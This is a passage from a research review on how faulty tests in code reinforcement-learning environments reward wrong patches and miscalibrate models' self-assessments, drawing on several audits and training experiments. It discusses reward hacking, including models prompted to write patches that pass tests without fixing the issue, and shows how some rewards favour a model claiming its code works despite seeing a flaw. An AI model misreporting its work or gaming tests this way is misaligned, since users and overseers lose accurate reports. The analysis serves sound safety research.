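GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, failed the tests 195 times. Adding the 61 refuted passes gives 256 wrong patches, of which the tests accepted 24%. If some of the 195 rejected patches were correct, as the evidence on over-strict tests suggests, this share (b) would be higher.

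GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest share of wrong passes in the table but the second-highest b. The GPT-4 agent failed most tasks outright, so the tests caught nearly all its wrong patches. A stronger model writes fewer wrong patches, but tests probably miss a larger share of them. The four studies judged wrongness by different standards, so the rise in b is suggestive at best. If the rise is real, false passes matter more to the self-assessments of strong models than of weak ones, even as the overall share of wrong passes declines.

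### Rajan's audit

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how many tasks would accept at least one wrong patch. Rajan had language models write patches intended to pass the tests without solving the issue, and counted a task if a passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch. Of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 22.4% accepted such a patch from Claude Sonnet 4. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The tests were the same both times, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests.

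The paper's first version, from June 2026, gave 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the November 2026 revision, Rajan compared every passing patch with the gold patch and found that three of the supposedly vulnerable tasks had passed only because the model submitted the correct fix.

The remaining figures still count differences that may be harmless. When only differences on an input stated in the issue are counted, the tests accepted a differing patch from Sonnet 4 on 8.2% of the tasks and from Sonnet 5.5 on 21.8%. Both models saw the beginning of the gold patch, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's figure fell from 57.8% to 32.0%. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

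A task counts as vulnerable if a single wrong patch passes its tests, so none of these rates is an estimate of b. Rajan's audit of training data is more informative about the errors that models make while trying to solve a task.

#### Wrong fixes in training data

SWE-smith is a collection of training tasks built by inserting bugs into working code, with issues written by a language model. The gold patch reverses the inserted bug. SWE-smith's creators released 5,016 *trajectories*, records of an agent working through a task, which they had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each one because its patch passed the tests.

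Rajan extracted 3,973 of the patches, found that 280 matched the gold patch, and tested a sample of the rest, one per task from 12 projects. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a short program that calls the changed code with several inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. Rajan ran it with both patches and obtained a clear result for 873 patches:

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
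|---|---|---|
| Different from the gold patch on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 narrowed the 169 patches to 60 by judging each difference against the issue. It classed 91 as harmless, for example because results came out in another order or format, and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. A second model, which had not seen these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and judged another 32 patches wrong. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of the cases. The sample leaves out patches identical to the gold patch, and including them would lower the 6.9% rate by about half a percentage point.

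One wrong fix to a registry of lexers, the components that split source code into words and symbols, passed its tests but loads only 400 of the 589 lexers. A programmer could make this mistake without intending to fool a test. If the trajectory ends with the claim that the registry works again, a model trained on it also learns from a false statement about the code.

R2E-Gym, another training set, takes its tasks from real changes to software projects. Of 485 patches for these tasks, 16.7% differed from the gold patch on a case the issue describes, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes. The share that differed only on inputs the issue does not describe was higher than in SWE-smith (59% against 41%). Rajan attributes the higher share to the gold patches, which often add a whole feature that developers could reasonably build in several ways.

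In a later sample from a third collection, Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan confirmed wrong fixes in nine of 384 patches (2.3%) and regards this as a lower bound. In two of the nine, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue would have passed. Bundled work had the opposite effect in the SymPy task with three issues behind one description, where it caused correct fixes to fail.

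### An honest bug report that loses reward

The studies above graded finished patches, and none rewarded a model for its statements, so the effect of such a reward has to be worked out from the formulas.

Take the SymPy patch that skips the check for imaginary coordinates. Suppose a model writes it, reads it again and notices that a point with imaginary coordinates would now be accepted. It has no time left to find a better fix. It puts the chance that its patch works at 5%, allowing for the possibility that it has misread the code. Suppose also that the hidden tests accept 60% of patches with a flaw of this sort. Its average rewards are then:

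| Statement | Reward if the tests pass | Reward if the tests fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0975 | 0.9975 | 0.4575 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.6375 |
| "It does not work" (yes-or-no reward) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "It works" (yes-or-no reward) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first three rows use the Brier reward. Reporting 5%, the model's honest estimate for the code, earns 0.3025 less on average than reporting 60%. Even reporting 95% earns more than reporting 5%. With the yes-or-no reward, the model earns 0.6 for reporting that the patch works and 0.4 for reporting that it does not.

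The Brier reward at least favors noticing the bug. A model that missed it might have estimated 95%, and lowering that to 60% raises the expected reward by 0.1225. Noticing the bug doesn't increase the yes-or-no reward, because "it works" is the best claim either way. But neither reward gives the model a reason to tell the user about the bug, because writing "this also accepts imaginary coordinates" next to the 60% wouldn't change its score. Attempts in which the model reasons about the bug and lowers its estimate to 5% would tend to score worse than attempts in which it doesn't, so GRPO might also make such reasoning rarer.

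The 60% is invented and well above the estimates of b for whole sets of patches. With b at 24% and no false fails, a patch with a 5% chance of being correct passes about 28% of the time. Reporting 5% then lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.05 compared with reporting 28%, and under the yes-or-no reward the honest answer earns the most, 0.72 on average. The yes-or-no reward therefore favours a false claim only for flaws that the tests miss more than half the time. The Brier reward pulls the estimate upwards for every flaw that the tests sometimes miss, by an amount that depends on how often they miss it.

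For some kinds of flaw, the tests may well accept 60% of wrong patches. Tests often try only the example in the issue, so a model could learn that mistakes on other inputs rarely lower its reward. It would then state a low probability of success for patches that fail on the user's example and a high one for patches that fail on other inputs.

The evidence is less clear on whether it could also recognise the tasks with lenient tests. Rajan found that 134 public submissions passed the tasks vulnerable to Sonnet 5.5 more often than other tasks of the same difficulty, by 28.6 percentage points. Most of this gap seems to arise because a task has to be passable before a wrong patch can pass it. Pooling three runs left some evidence of a further effect, which Rajan calls real but modest.

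The model would score higher still by repairing the patch. If the repair is certain to pass, the model can state 100% and earn 1 instead of 0.76. With the added point for success, it earns 1 instead of 0.36, so the incentive to repair is stronger. But a model cannot repair every fault it notices, and a user most needs an honest report about the faults that remain.

### Which question the model is answering

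Whether the 60% is dishonest depends on what the model was asked. If the question was "How likely are the hidden tests to pass?", then 60% is correct and 5% is a poor forecast. The model can forecast 60% and still believe that its patch is broken, because the tests may miss the fault. The reward depends on the outcome the model was asked to predict, so training on it need not teach the model to misstate anything.

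If the question is "Does your code work?", the same 60% is misleading, because the model has seen a specific fault and its answer hides how sure it is of that fault. The yes-or-no version is worse, because the model must assert something it has good reason to think false to earn the higher reward. Repeatedly rewarding such answers could plausibly teach a model to put what the grader will accept ahead of what it believes. We cannot tell from the formulas how far this habit would carry over to work for real users, who have no hidden tests.

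A model that has not noticed the fault, by contrast, may sincerely believe the patch works and state 95% confidence. A false pass then confirms this mistaken belief and teaches the model nothing about the bug. The model is poorly calibrated but not dishonest.

For some patches, nobody knows the right answer, such as the one that leaves matplotlib's canvas empty. A model might sensibly report 70% confidence and explain that it is unclear whether the user needs the canvas after loading. If the tests reliably accept such patches, training moves the 70% towards 100%, even though the doubt was justified and the user could have resolved it.

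A developer could ask the model how likely its code is to be correct and how likely it is to pass the hidden tests, but the tests can check only the second answer. If the developer uses the test result to score both answers, the model gets the most reward by giving the same probability for each.

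## MBPP: what training on a weak test suite does to a model

Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym shows that their tests accept some wrong fixes, but not how training on such tests affects a model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, July 2026) studies that question in a controlled experiment. Zhang trained small models on short Python exercises, basing the reward on a weak test suite in some runs and a much stronger one in others. The weak tests did little measurable harm to the models' coding. But Zhang rewarded only code, and the same test errors could do more harm when a model is rewarded for assessing its own work.

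### Two test suites for the same exercises

The exercises come from MBPP, a collection of small programming problems with about three tests each. One exercise is to find the longest run of capital letters in a string. EvalPlus, a project that began with *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), generates more tests by having a language model write new inputs and by altering existing ones. Its extension of MBPP, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

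Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 exercises for 400 steps of GRPO, with eight attempts per group. A solution earned the reward by passing the original tests in the weak arm and the extra tests in the strong arm. Both arms used the same exercises, random seeds and computing budget. Zhang ran each arm with five seeds and repeated the design with two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Zhang then compared the models' skill by running the extra tests on their solutions to 292 *held-out* exercises, which none of them had trained on.

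A self-assessment reward would require hidden tests, but MBPP's original tests are not always hidden. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the usual MBPP prompt includes a few tests after the description.

Zhang preregistered the main questions by fixing them and the method of analysis before collecting the data. The other findings are exploratory and are weaker evidence, because a researcher who has seen the data can unintentionally choose the analysis that gives the most striking result.

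### Predicting where the reward will leak

Before training, Zhang had each model write 16 solutions to every exercise and ran both test suites on them. An exercise's *leakiness* is the share of solutions that fail an extra test, among those that pass the original tests. If ten solutions pass the original tests and four of those fail an extra test, the leakiness is 0.4. The four are only suspected false passes, because the extra tests can also be wrong.

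This check predicted quite well which exercises would have suspected false passes rewarded during training. The rank correlation between an exercise's leakiness and the share of its rewarded solutions that were suspect was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 of 250 exercises where the check found leaks, 45.9% of the rewarded solutions were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Both results were preregistered, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

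Sixteen solutions are too few to find every leak. Solutions written during training revealed leaks in 74 exercises that the check had marked as clean. The check also needs a stronger test suite for comparison, which EvalPlus provides for MBPP but most repository tasks lack. Where one exists, repairs can be limited to the worst exercises. Zhang estimates that fixing the tests of the worst 18 would remove about half of the suspected false passes.

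### What the weak tests cost and what they rewarded

| Result for the Qwen model | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out advantage of training on the strong tests | 0.20 points (upper bound 0.75) | Preregistered |
| Correlation between predicted and actual leakage | 0.80 | Preregistered |
| Additional training reward in the weak arm | 8.37 points | Exploratory |
| Suspected false passes verified as wrong code | 47.57% of 2,821 | Exploratory |

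The preregistered question about skill was whether the weak tests would lower the model's score on held-out exercises by 1.5 percentage points or more. The 95% upper confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points, which rules that out. But training raised held-out scores by only about 2 points in either arm, so the experiment doesn't rule out a loss that is substantial relative to the gain, since 0.75 points would be more than a third of it.

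The average may also hide harm on some exercises. On the 47 held-out MBPP exercises with leaks, the strong arm finished 1.60 points ahead, while on the other 81 there was almost no difference. This comparison is exploratory, and the difference was reversed with the deepseek model.

The model in the weak arm earned the reward on about 59% of its attempts, 8.37 percentage points more than the model in the strong arm. Suspected false passes made up 8.82% of all its attempts, or about 15% of the rewarded ones.

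Zhang examined all 2,821 to see how many of these were actually wrong. Many had failed because of flaws in the extra tests. EvalPlus gets the expected answers by running a reference solution, and the one for the capital-letters exercise has a bug. As a result, the extra tests expect 0 for the string "Aaa", although its longest run of capitals is 1. Other tests use inputs that the exercise does not allow, or reject correct code for being slow.

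Zhang wrote rules for excluding such cases and verified the remaining 1,342 solutions as wrong. The share of verified errors fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as Zhang found more defects in the extra tests. One person made all these rulings, and the uncertainty is wide (36% to 61%) because many solutions come from the same few exercises. The shares for the other two models were 45.37% and 62.78%, and the higher figure came from the least thorough audit.

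### Errors that predate training

The model did not seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. Suspected false passes made up 14.5% of rewarded solutions in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang found 11 exercises on which the same wrong outputs kept earning reward. On nine of them, those outputs were at least as common among the untrained models' solutions that passed the original tests. The 55 wrong programs in the largest group of recurring errors were all different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

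A preregistered follow-up with the deepseek and Llama models doubled the training to 800 steps and found no growth in false passes either. The result is fairly firm for deepseek, but the Llama runs could easily have missed a moderate rise.

GRPO helps explain this. When a group contains a correct solution and a false pass, both receive the full reward, so training favours neither. The weak tests favour wrong code outright only when every passing solution in a group is wrong. In the Qwen runs, 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing solution had only suspect passes.

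Gupta and Joshi class these as errors that a model cannot exploit, unlike the errors researchers plant in experiments, which the model can trigger at will and which make its accuracy collapse. They also note that a model may be too weak to find an exploitable error. A model with 1.5 billion parameters might therefore fail to exploit a weakness that a larger one would.

### Whether larger models lose more

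Several studies with larger models report bigger gains in coding skill from better tests. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on the same contest problems twice, once with weaker tests and once with stronger ones. Its success rate on 105 new problems fell from 38.48% to 36.95% with the weaker tests and rose to 39.42% with the stronger ones. The gap was wider when the model had ten tries per problem (57.14% with the weaker tests, 64.76% with the stronger).

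A model eight times larger showed a similar difference. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of problems while varying the tests. Better tests alone raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, from 65.41 to 67.84. In *CodeContests+* (2025), another 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 to 2.6 points, depending on the problems' difficulty.

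But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of false passes. When He and colleagues checked both suites on another model's programs, the weaker tests rejected about 21% of the correct programs and the stronger ones about 8%. The original tests in the *CodeContests+* comparison rejected nearly every correct solution to more than 4,000 problems. So some or all of the gains could come from removing false fails. Still, it would be unwise to assume that weak tests are as harmless to a large model's coding as they were to the small models' coding after 400 steps.

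### Models judging their own false passes

In an exploratory study separate from the training experiment, Zhang also investigated whether stronger models can recognize their own false passes. Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each wrote four solutions to each of the 378 exercises in MBPP+. Of DeepSeek's solutions, 1,442 passed the original tests, but 217 of those failed the extra tests. Of MiMo's, 1,285 passed the original tests, but 175 of those failed the extra tests. Each model then read its own passing solutions, without running them, and gave each a probability of passing.

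The scores below measure how often a model gave a lower probability to a randomly chosen false pass than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A model that guessed would score 0.5, and one that always gave the false pass the lower probability would score 1.

| Judge | Own solutions | The other large model's solutions | Small models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.617 | 0.591 | 0.894 |
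| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.639 | 0.592 | 0.786 |

Both models did only slightly better than chance when judging their own work and much better when judging the small models' work. Each did no better on the other large model's solutions than on its own, which suggests that the difficulty wasn't a blind spot for their own mistakes. Zhang's preregistered comparison of how well the two models judged DeepSeek's solutions was inconclusive. In a further test, Zhang told the models whose code they were reading, sometimes falsely, and found no sign that either was more lenient towards its own mistakes.

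Differences between the sets of solutions may explain part of the gap. The small models' set contained only verified errors, whereas the large models' false passes were any solutions that failed the extra tests. Some of those solutions may be correct code that a defective test rejected. A judge that rightly approved such code would score lower, and the problem is probably worse for strong models, because they write less incorrect code.

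The models' limited ability to tell false passes from genuine ones may come from giving lower probabilities on exercises that looked tricky, rather than from spotting bugs. About 85% of DeepSeek's false passes and 78% of MiMo's were on exercises where the model had no genuine pass for comparison. Within single exercises, Zhang found no reliable sign that either model could tell the two apart. The results cover only two models and one collection of exercises, so they are weak evidence about strong models in general.

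### The same errors under a self-assessment reward

Every false pass also mislabels the model's statement about its code, so the weak tests could damage calibration while barely affecting the code. If all wrong attempts at an exercise are equally likely to pass, GRPO reinforces the same code as it would with stronger tests, but a Brier reward pulls the model's stated probability up to the inflated pass rate.

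Zhang's figures allow a rough estimate of the overconfidence. In the weak arm, 58.8% of attempts passed the original tests and 50.0% passed both suites. A model perfectly calibrated to the original tests would state an average probability of 58.8%. That would be about 4 points too high if only the verified errors count, and 9 points if all the suspected ones do. On the exercises with known leaks, 45.9% of the passing solutions were suspect. If the same share of suspect solutions was wrong there as in the audit overall, about 22% of the passing solutions were wrong, so a model that learned to expect a pass on those exercises would be badly overconfident. These are inferences, because none of the models in the training experiment stated a probability.

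A developer might not notice the problem, because researchers often measure calibration with the same kind of tests. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) compared models' confidence in their code on MBPP and other collections with whether the code passed all the tests, and found that the confidence was poorly calibrated. A model both trained and measured with the original MBPP tests could appear perfectly calibrated while being too confident about wrong code.

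Zhang's evidence that the errors predate training suggests less harm. If the model was already confident in its wrong solutions, a false pass merely fails to correct it. The closest thing to a confidence measurement in the training experiment also suggests less harm. Zhang examined the probability that the deepseek and Llama models assigned to each token of their own code. This hardly distinguished false passes from genuine ones (0.52 to 0.54 on the scale above), and training barely changed it. A model that cannot distinguish them could learn only a general overconfidence of 4 to 9 points, which a developer who knew the error rates could correct.

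But these token probabilities are not statements about whether the code works, and Zhang's reward gave the models no reason to adjust them. A self-assessment reward would give a model reason to adjust the confidence it states. The number of wrong programs may stay flat because the model has to produce each one, whereas it can easily say 90% instead of 70%, and GRPO can reinforce the higher number from the first step.

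Training on the original tests could also remove some of the larger models' justified doubts. DeepSeek gave a probability below 50% to 239 of the 1,442 solutions that passed those tests, and 64 of the 239 failed the extra tests. Under a Brier reward based on the original tests, it would have earned more by stating 90% for all 239. Under one based on the extra tests, its low estimates for the 64 would have earned more than stating 90%, although a few of those solutions may be correct code that a faulty extra test rejected.

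## SWE-Gym: label errors in a training set

Tasks from real software projects rarely have a second, stronger test suite like the one for MBPP, so researchers must find faulty tests some other way. In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues, who did not run the MBPP experiment, audited the tests in SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 Python tasks based on GitHub issues, each with its project installed and ready to run. Pan, Wang and colleagues introduced the set in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). In more than half of the tasks they judged, Zhang and colleagues found a test that rejects a reasonable fix. These tasks are most common among those the model never solves, where they hardly affect a coding reward but could do a lot of harm under a self-assessment reward.

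### Auditing every assertion

A test usually contains several *assertions*, individual checks such as "this call returns 0". Zhang and colleagues had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. They gave the models the issue, the tests, the gold patch and related code, but not how often anyone had solved the task. If neither model rated any assertion as one that could reject a correct fix, the task passed the audit.

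Otherwise, each model wrote a *witness*, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the suspect detail. For example, if an assertion checks for an exact error message, the witness raises the same error with different wording. The model then ran the hidden tests on its witness. A task counted as having a false fail if a suspect assertion rejected a witness that the model considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

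When both models had confidently flagged a task, each judged only its own witness. For 374 other tasks, mostly ones where the ratings differed or were uncertain, each model reviewed the other's witness and the two debated once. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects a reasonable fix. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the issue does not request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each contributed to about a fifth of them.

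The two models' judgments still differed on 128 of the 1,091 tasks. One of these tasks comes from MONAI, a library for medical imaging. The issue describes a problem with zero-dimensional arrays, but the test also uses the plain integer 5. One model classified the integer as a separate request, while the other cited the issue's use of an integer to demonstrate the cause of the bug.

Running a witness proves that it fails the tests, but a model still has to judge whether it is a reasonable fix. The evidence is stronger for 810 tasks, where both models' witnesses failed the same test. The witnesses also seem sound in other respects, since 98.3% of them passed every pass-to-pass test.

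Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, without AI assistance and without knowing the audit's verdicts. Both concluded that 33 of 45 flagged assertions required something that neither the issue nor the repository settles. The 33 included all eight assertions from tasks the model never solved and 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. Among 30 assertions that the audit had not flagged, one researcher found three such requirements and the other found one. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high, mainly because of the easier tasks. There is little sign that the audit missed many flawed tasks, since a closer look at 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks found only two flawed ones.

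*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) provides an outside comparison, because its annotators labelled tasks where the pull request and the issue do not match. The audit found false fails in 82% of the SWE-Gym tasks they labelled as having tests or patches that go beyond the issue, and in 37% of the others. The agreement is weaker for tasks that the model sometimes solves (46% against 25%).

### Tasks that the model never solves

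To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, the model they planned to train, attempt each task eight times. They then drew a training set of 512 original tasks. The model had never solved 77 of these and had sometimes solved the other 435. The audit found that 74% of the never-solved tasks and 20% of the sometimes-solved ones had a test that rejects correct fixes. Including tasks that the researchers later repaired raises these shares to 83% and 28%.

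Counting only the verdicts that both models upheld still leaves a gap, 68% versus 13%. PAIChecker's human labels also show a gap, 61% versus 21%, in the larger pool from which the training set came.

Flawed tasks are also more common among unsolved tasks in other collections. In SWE-bench Verified, Wang, Xu and He found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used an automated judge on SWE-rebench, another training collection, and found many more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved.

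A small omission from an issue may make an easy task unsolvable. One example is moto-4846, a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code offline. The issue reports that removing a nonexistent permission causes no error, whereas Amazon's service raises `ResourceNotFoundException`. The hidden test checks for that exception but also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource," which the issue doesn't mention. Both witnesses raised the right exception with a different message and failed, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts. When Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to the issue giving the message, the model passed seven of eight attempts.

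They tried to repair 588 tasks by adding the missing requirement and accepted 184 of the results. On the repaired tasks they measured both before and after the change, the model passed an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. When they re-measured tasks they had not changed, the average stayed the same.

Some of this improvement may come from hints. In a task from DVC, a tool for managing data files, the issue concerns metrics and plots, but the test calls a method named `DvcTree.open`. The repaired issue has to name that method, which also shows the model where to make the fix. The model again went from zero passes to seven, but here it received more help than the wording of an error message.

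### Wrong patches that pass

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false passes among 1,854 distinct patches by Qwen3.5-9B that passed the tests of audited tasks. The two large models labelled each patch without seeing the tests or the gold patch. A patch counted as a false pass only if both models called it incorrect and a script demonstrated the error. The script had to give the same output with the original code and the gold patch, but a different output with Qwen3.5-9B's patch.

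By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong and 37.3% were undetermined. Both models agreed that the remaining 36.6% were correct. The undetermined group includes 172 patches that both models considered incorrect, but neither model had a working demonstration.

The true share could be higher than 26.1%, because the rule only catches patches that break something that used to work and misses patches that fix half of the issue. It could also be lower, because one human checker agreed with only ten of the fifteen false passes they both examined, and the other with twelve. The large undetermined group makes a higher figure more likely.

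Unlike false fails, false passes were common at every level of difficulty. They made up 19% to 36% of passing patches across tasks the model solved anywhere from once in eight attempts to every time. A developer can find many over-strict tests by looking at the tasks a model never solves, but has no similar shortcut for finding low-coverage tests.

### What audited tasks did for coding

To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, three times each, rewarding it for passing the tests. The first set contained original tasks, and the second contained audited tasks of matching difficulty. The third used a common shortcut: it was the original set, but with the tasks the model never solved replaced by tasks it sometimes solved. The fourth contained the audited tasks with new tests added to catch false passes. They then scored the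 models on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on version 2 of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
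| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points more on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points more on SWE-bench Pro than training on the original tasks. These differences are uncertain because each set had only three runs, and the two sets' results overlap on each benchmark. But averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so most of the benefit must come from replacing flawed tasks with sound ones.

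Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no such gain. One poor run pulled the average down, but even without that run the gain would be 2.3 points, well below the 3.9 from audited tasks. This shortcut helps less because training on a coding reward hardly uses the flawed tasks it removes. The original set had 57 flawed tasks that the model never solved. They supplied 11.1% of the groups of attempts during training but only 0.9% of the groups with unequal rewards, which are the only groups GRPO learns from.

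Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved had far more influence, supplying 19.5% of those groups. In one of them, the model has to make pandas warn users who pass JSON text directly to `read_json`. The issue doesn't say how to word the warning, but the hidden test requires the maintainers' exact wording. In one group, all eight patches added a warning. The two that used the maintainers' wording passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. GRPO therefore reinforced wording that was irrelevant to the fix.

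Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found a milder effect when they deliberately added false fails to arithmetic training. When the checker rejected correct answers in one format, the model switched to another and then improved as usual, so the errors only delayed learning. A coding model can't adapt in a similar way when a test requires a sentence that the task doesn't state, because it would have to guess the sentence.

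The extra tests against false passes made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores. They covered 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false passes in a sample from training. Training reward on those tasks was about 13 points lower, but it fell by roughly as much when Zhang and colleagues used the extra tests to rescore patches from earlier runs trained without them. So training with the extra tests had barely changed how the model wrote code. The model may still have written slightly fewer wrong patches without scoring higher, because some wrong patches also pass the benchmarks' own tests.

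### Arctic-SWE

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Arctic-SWE* that stronger tests improve coding. They had Qwen3.8-27B audit 17,861 tasks from three other training collections. For each task, the model wrote plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differ from the gold patch, then graded both with the scorer used in training. It judged the tests too loose in 30.0% of tasks and too strict in 17.6%.

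One task with loose tests is to rename a class in the Amaranth project from `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. A patch that only adds `EnumType` as a second name for the class passes all 20 tests.

The 17.6% can't be compared directly with SWE-Gym's 55%. Liu and colleagues gave each task a single verdict, so a task with loose tests does not count as over-strict even if its tests also reject some correct fixes. They also counted another 6.9% of tasks separately, after rewriting the issues to include what the tests require.

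They then strengthened the tests of 4,889 tasks from the loose group and trained Qwen3.5-4B on those tasks separately with the old tests and the new ones. The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most of the paper's comparisons use single runs, so some of this gap may be due to chance.

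There are also reasons to expect a larger effect than in SWE-Gym. Every task in this experiment had loose tests, compared with 143 of 512 for Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if the original code already passed it, so their tests catch patches that break existing behaviour. But in two of Liu and colleagues' three collections, 84% of the added tests fail on the original code, so they mostly check whether the patch makes the requested change. A model may well learn more when it is no longer rewarded for patches like the Amaranth one, which leave the requested work undone.

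The two studies agree about tasks that a model keeps failing. In a separate experiment on R2E-Gym, Liu and colleagues dropped a task once every attempt had failed on three consecutive visits, and any change in accuracy was within the noise. For a coding reward, keeping such tasks in the training set seems to matter little, apart from the computing time they use.

### When every attempt fails

None of these models stated how likely its code was to work, so the consequences for self-assessment are inferences from the reward formulas and the counts above.

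When every attempt in a group fails, a coding reward gives GRPO no signal, but a Brier reward still favours lower stated probabilities. Suppose all eight attempts at moto-4846 raise the right exception but with a message that the hidden tests reject. An attempt that states a 0.9 probability that its code works receives a reward of 0.19, and one that states 0.2 receives 0.96, so training on this task teaches the model to state lower probabilities for correct code.

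The stated probabilities have to differ for this to happen, but a small difference is enough. Suppose seven of the eight attempts state 0.9 and one states 0.8. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the 0.8 receives an advantage of about 2.65. Under a coding reward, a lone passing patch among seven failures receives the same advantage. The variant that Zhang and colleagues used skips the division. With that variant, the advantage would be 0.15 for the 0.8 and 0.875 for the lone pass, so the choice of variant could greatly affect how fast a model learns false doubt.

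A filter that some developers already use would not prevent this. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Gupta and Joshi describe, discards groups in which all attempts earn the same reward. With a coding reward, it removes every group in which all attempts fail, but with a Brier reward, those groups have unequal rewards and stay in. The filter would have to compare test results instead of rewards to remove them.

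With a coding reward, the 57 flawed never-solved tasks in the SWE-Gym counts supplied 0.9% of the groups from which the model learned anything. That share rises to 11.1% if the model's stated probabilities are rewarded and vary in every group. This set understates the problem, because Zhang and colleagues limited never-solved tasks to 15% of it. In the pool from which they drew it, 54% of the tasks were never solved and 71% of those were flawed, so a developer who trained on the whole pool would be using a set in which almost four in ten tasks were both flawed and never solved.

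Some of the resulting doubt would be justified, because a model can write bad code for a task with bad tests. Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect assertions from some tests and regraded patches that had failed during training. Their counts imply that 115 of 349 failed patches then passed on nine never-solved tasks where the assertions could be removed. If those patches were correct, a well-calibrated model would give its patches for these tasks an average probability of about 0.33 of being correct, and the original tests would push that towards 0. An honest model would lose about 0.11 in reward per statement as a result.

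Label errors reduce the reward for an accurate assessment more when the model's code is usually right. In another moto task, the issue is a request to paginate the results of one function, but the hidden tests also check for pagination in a second function. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test of the second function, and one passed. A model that stated 0.75, roughly the share of attempts that did what was requested, would receive an average reward of 0.45, compared with 0.98 for stating 0.025, the share that passed.

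Averaging over several attempts does not correct label errors caused by a faulty test. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proposes training confidence on the share of correct answers in a group, which is less noisy than a single result. But if a test rejects every correct patch, that share is 0 however many attempts the model makes. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied such errors in programs that check answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight attempts. Eight attempts therefore provided about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. Problem difficulty may explain part of this correlation, and nobody has published the same measurement for code.

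Dropping tasks the model never solves therefore seems more attractive for a self-assessment reward than it did for coding, because it would remove many cases that train the model to doubt correct fixes. But it would also remove tasks with valid tests that are too hard for the model, where it should learn to have low confidence. A model trained only on tasks it sometimes solves might become overconfident when a user gives it a task beyond its ability. Some of the remaining tasks would also be faulty, since 97 of the 512 tasks in the filtered SWE-Gym set still had tests that reject correct fixes.

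Repairing a task avoids this trade-off. Once the issue for moto-4846 includes the missing message, seven of eight attempts pass, and the average reward for stating a probability of 0.9 is 0.89 instead of 0.19.

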